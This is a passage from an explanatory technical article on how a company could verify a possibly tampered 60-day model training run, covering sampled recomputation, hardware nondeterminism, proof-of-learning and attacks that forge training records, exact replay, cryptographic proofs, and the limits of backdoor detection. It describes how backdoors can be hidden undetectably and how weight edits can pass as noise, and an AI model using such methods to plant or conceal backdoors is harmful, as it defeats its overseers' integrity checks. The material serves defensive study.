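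Engineers face a similar choice when there is no attacker. *SCOUT* (2026) deals with hardware faults that corrupt a training run and get into its recent checkpoints before anyone notices. Its system replays parts of the computation during training and accepts a checkpoint for recovery only after two consecutive rounds of checks. The company could likewise restart from the last verified checkpoint instead of the newest one, though it would have to run the checks on separate machines.

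### Recomputing a sample of the run

Repeating 21 days of training is expensive, and the intruder may have changed nothing. The company could instead test the original run by loading a saved checkpoint on a clean machine, training for one day on the recorded data, and comparing the result with the next saved checkpoint. With sixty daily checkpoints, it could choose from sixty intervals to test.

If *b* of the 60 intervals are altered and the company checks six at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

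1 − C(60 − b, 6) ÷ C(60, 6)

Here C(n, 6) is the number of ways to choose six things from n. The chance is 10% if one interval was altered, 54% if seven were, as might happen after a week with a malicious loss function, and 93% if all 21 intervals since day 40 were.

The 10% figure is the worrying one, because an intruder who edits the weights once, on day 50, alters only one interval. Shorter intervals don't help, since the chance of catching a single edit is always the share of intervals that the company checks. If the company trusts the date, it can draw its six checks from the last 21 intervals, which raises the chance to 29%. To reach 95% it would have to check 20 of the 21, so it might as well resume from day 39.

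Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this kind of sampling on three types of small network with up to 500,000 parameters. Their main target was a researcher who skips part of the training and invents the missing records. They checked ten segments of 50 training steps each. When 10% of the run was invented, 31–49% of the fake runs passed, and when half was invented, none did. For a single altered segment, such as one used to plant a backdoor, they put the chance of detection at 1.5–12%.

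All of these figures hold only under certain conditions:

- Someone fixed the record before the intruder could edit it, and the intruder couldn't predict which intervals the company would check. Otherwise they could tamper with the others. Nguyen and colleagues draw the segments using a random value that exists only after the trainer has committed to the record.
- The inputs are clean. If the intruder changed the stored training code or data, the clean machine will use the same bad inputs and reproduce the backdoor perfectly.
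- Each check is conclusive, so an altered interval always fails and an honest one always passes.

The company should also confirm that each interval starts from the exact file that ended the previous one, and that the last interval ends with the released model. This check needs only the recorded hashes and would expose a checkpoint that someone swapped between two intervals. Nguyen and colleagues left it to a later version of their system, noting that without it a trainer could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another.

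### Why an honest repeat may not match

The last condition is hard to meet because two honest computations often give slightly different weights. Computers round the result of nearly every sum, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

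A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of threads. Different types of processor split them differently, so their results differ slightly, and training carries each difference into the next step. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) could repeat a run exactly on one type of processor, but the same run on another type produced a different model, even with the same random seed and deterministic settings. The number of examples that a processor handles together can also change the result. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers at Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in a finished model's answers to this, and later extended their fix to reinforcement learning.

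A company that wants exact checks should turn on the deterministic settings before training, because on day 75 it can't change how the original run added its numbers. It should also recheck on the same kind of hardware, with the work split in the same way.

Without an exact match, the company has to decide how large a difference to accept. Nguyen and colleagues measured each difference as a share of how far the weights moved during the segment. For one type of network, the tolerance they needed to avoid rejecting honest work ranged from 5% to 84%. A check with a tolerance of 84% can miss a lot of cheating, and in one case a segment passed even though the cheat had skipped 15 of its 50 steps.

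### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) relies on comparing a repeated interval of training with the saved one, so that owners can show they trained a model themselves. The owner keeps regular checkpoints, the order in which the run used the data, signatures of that data, and the training settings. A verifier repeats some of the steps and accepts those that end close enough to the saved weights. To save work, the verifier can check only the largest updates in each pass through the data, assuming that fake records contain suspiciously large jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record for a stolen model would take at least as much work as training it.

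Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, claimed to forge training records with much less computation than real training takes. One of their attacks alters training examples so that training on them barely changes the weights, then creates a series of closely spaced fake checkpoints that stay within the verifier's tolerance.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom also wrote the original proposal, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack worked only when the attacker could choose a loose tolerance. They couldn't get another of the attacks to work at all. But they built attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. They blamed the tolerance, which nobody knows how to set well without a better theory of training noise, and the practice of checking only the largest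 updates, which lets an attacker steer the verifier towards honest ones. They concluded that nobody can yet make this kind of check provably secure.

The forger in these papers is trying to claim a model, but the same weaknesses matter for the intruder in the running example, who wants to hide a change in someone else's. An intruder can keep an edit small enough to pass for noise, and a company that checks only the largest updates will probably miss it. The original security argument also depends on the attacker not knowing the random choices made during training, and an intruder with root can read those.

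### Making the repeat exact

Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance. In their method, the trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which usually removes the differences between processors' results. Occasionally a result falls so close to the boundary between two 32-bit values that one processor would round it up and another down. The trainer logs which way it rounded in these cases, and an auditor with a different processor uses the log to round the same way.

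The auditor repeats the training, hashes the same checkpoints and compares the hashes with the trainer's. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first interval where the two runs diverge. For sixty intervals, the search takes about six comparisons. If the auditor starts from a trusted day-39 checkpoint, the company would also learn on which day the weights first went wrong.

The method gave exact matches across three types of NVIDIA processor when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2–1.4 times as long as normal, and auditing took 1.3–1.7 times as long. The size of the log is the main obstacle to larger runs. A GPT-2 training step covering 512 tokens (pieces of text) added about 20 megabytes to the log. At that rate, a trillion tokens would need roughly 39 petabytes, and larger models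 produce more intermediate results per token. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines for later work.

*Verde* (2025) uses several trainers and a referee who settles disagreements between them. It needs at least one honest trainer, and according to the paper, trainers who rent the same data centre may share its faults. The company would also have to pay for a 60-day run at least twice.

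*OPEN-1B*, by Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), describes the largest exact replay so far among these methods. They work for Gensyn, which develops the software they used. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters for 29.5 days on six machines with eight GPUs each. The software fixes the order of every addition, the random numbers and the order of the data, so that other processors, even an Apple laptop's, can repeat a step and get identical bits. They publish a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step, and suggest that many volunteers each check a few steps.

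This takes about five times as long as ordinary optimised training. On the same cluster, the 60-day run in the running example would take 300 days, which adds far more than the 21 days the company is trying to save. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce this slowdown, partly by computing the hashes on the GPUs. An exact match makes each check conclusive, but volunteers who replay a tenth of the steps still have only a 10% chance of catching a single altered one.

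### Cryptographic proofs of training

A short cryptographic proof that the weights follow from the declared code and data would let the company verify the run without repeating it. The machines would produce this proof as they train. Someone who edited the weights in memory couldn't produce a valid proof for the result. This would remove the training machines from the trusted computing base for integrity, which none of the other measures does. The intruder could still copy the weights, and the proof would still be valid if the declared data were poisoned.

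The problem with proving a whole training run is the amount of computation required. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than a single answer from a model because it is long, often random, and involves far more computation. A comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At the Apertus run's 12,000 steps a day, a 60-day run has 720,000 steps. Proving them all at Kaizen's speed would take about 20 years, for a model about 7,000 times smaller than the one in the running example.

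Adapters are more promising because training them changes few parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports, from its own measurements, 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step and about a fifth of a second to check the final proof on a laptop. At that rate, proving a 10,000-step job would take at least 47 hours.

Liang and colleagues' method lets a trainer prove how a finished checkpoint scores on test text without revealing its weights, and it handles models of up to 13 billion parameters. The trainer first commits to the checkpoint, and an auditor then chooses the text. The proof takes 131 seconds for the largest model, a figure obtained by adding separate measurements of the main operations. A backdoored model would pass, because the auditor doesn't know the trigger and so almost certainly won't include it in the text. Although the paper's title calls the method a "proof of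 training", Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with a tolerance (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 parameters | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining, mostly for a reference run | The sampled segments are close to honest ones |
| Replay with logged rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | 1.2–1.4 times normal training, then 1.3–1.7 times for the audit | The whole run matches exactly |
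| Replay with a fixed order (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion | About 5 times normal training | The repeated steps match exactly |
| Proof of each step (Kaizen) | 10.1 million | About 15 minutes per step | The proved steps followed the declared method |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds per proof, plus the commitment | The finished model really gets that score |

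For the company in the running example, none of these is better than going back to a good checkpoint. They would be more useful to a company without one, or to a customer who wants evidence from someone other than the producer, but only if the producer prepared for them before training.

### Can the company just examine the finished model?

There is a mathematical reason not to rely on backdoor tests to decide whether to keep the day-60 model, even though testing would be much cheaper. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results, each under standard assumptions about what is hard to compute.

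The first result concerns testers who can only query the model. An attacker can backdoor any model by adding a check for a digital signature. An input with a valid signature hidden in it triggers the backdoor, and the model treats all other inputs normally. To find a trigger, a tester would have to break the signature scheme by forging a signature, so more testing doesn't help. But a tester who can read the weights may notice the added check.

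The second result covers testers who have the weights, the architecture and the training data. It is stronger but applies to far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for certain methods that transform the input using fixed random numbers and train only what comes after. The attacker uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers. Rerunning the training with the recorded numbers would then reproduce the tampered model exactly, so "clean inputs" has to include the source of randomness.

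Large language models don't learn this way, because training adjusts nearly all of their weights. The second result therefore doesn't prove that someone can hide a backdoor in a language model from a tester who has the weights. It also doesn't show that ordinary backdoors are hard to find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't plant a cryptographically protected backdoor. That is reassuring about malicious datasets, but the intruder in the running example had root and could edit the weights directly.

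Recent tests on language models have had mixed results. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a method that looks for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The method detected every backdoor tested, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate (smaller updates). After a correction for the size of the updates, it flagged none of the six. That is encouraging, but with only six clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be almost 40%. For one of the three model families, the threshold was based on a single clean model. The company in the running example has no clean models trained in a comparable way, which it would need to set its own threshold.

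*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that needs no access to the weights. The method feeds a model's answers back to it as new questions until a trigger turns up. On the most favourable of six models, a trigger turned up in 10 of 142 rounds (7%). On clean models, the method gave 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds (0.17%). A tester would run many rounds, which raises the chance of both detection and false alarms. If the rounds are independent, 100 of them would almost certainly expose a backdoor as easy to find as that one, but would also raise a false alarm on about 16% of clean models. Both false alarms came from the same model, so the false-alarm risk probably varies a lot between models.

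Another approach is to let the model write freely and hope that it repeats a trigger it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor, and even that one wouldn't have set it off. The paper proposes a rival method, so a poor result helped its case, but one in 512 is very low. The method might work even less well on an intruder's direct edit to the weights, which needn't leave any memorised text.

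The company should run such scans anyway, because they take very little compute compared with 21 days of training. If a scan finds a real trigger, the company can test it on each earlier checkpoint to see when the behaviour first appeared, which may also correct the estimated date of the intrusion. If the scans find nothing, the company should still go back to day 39.
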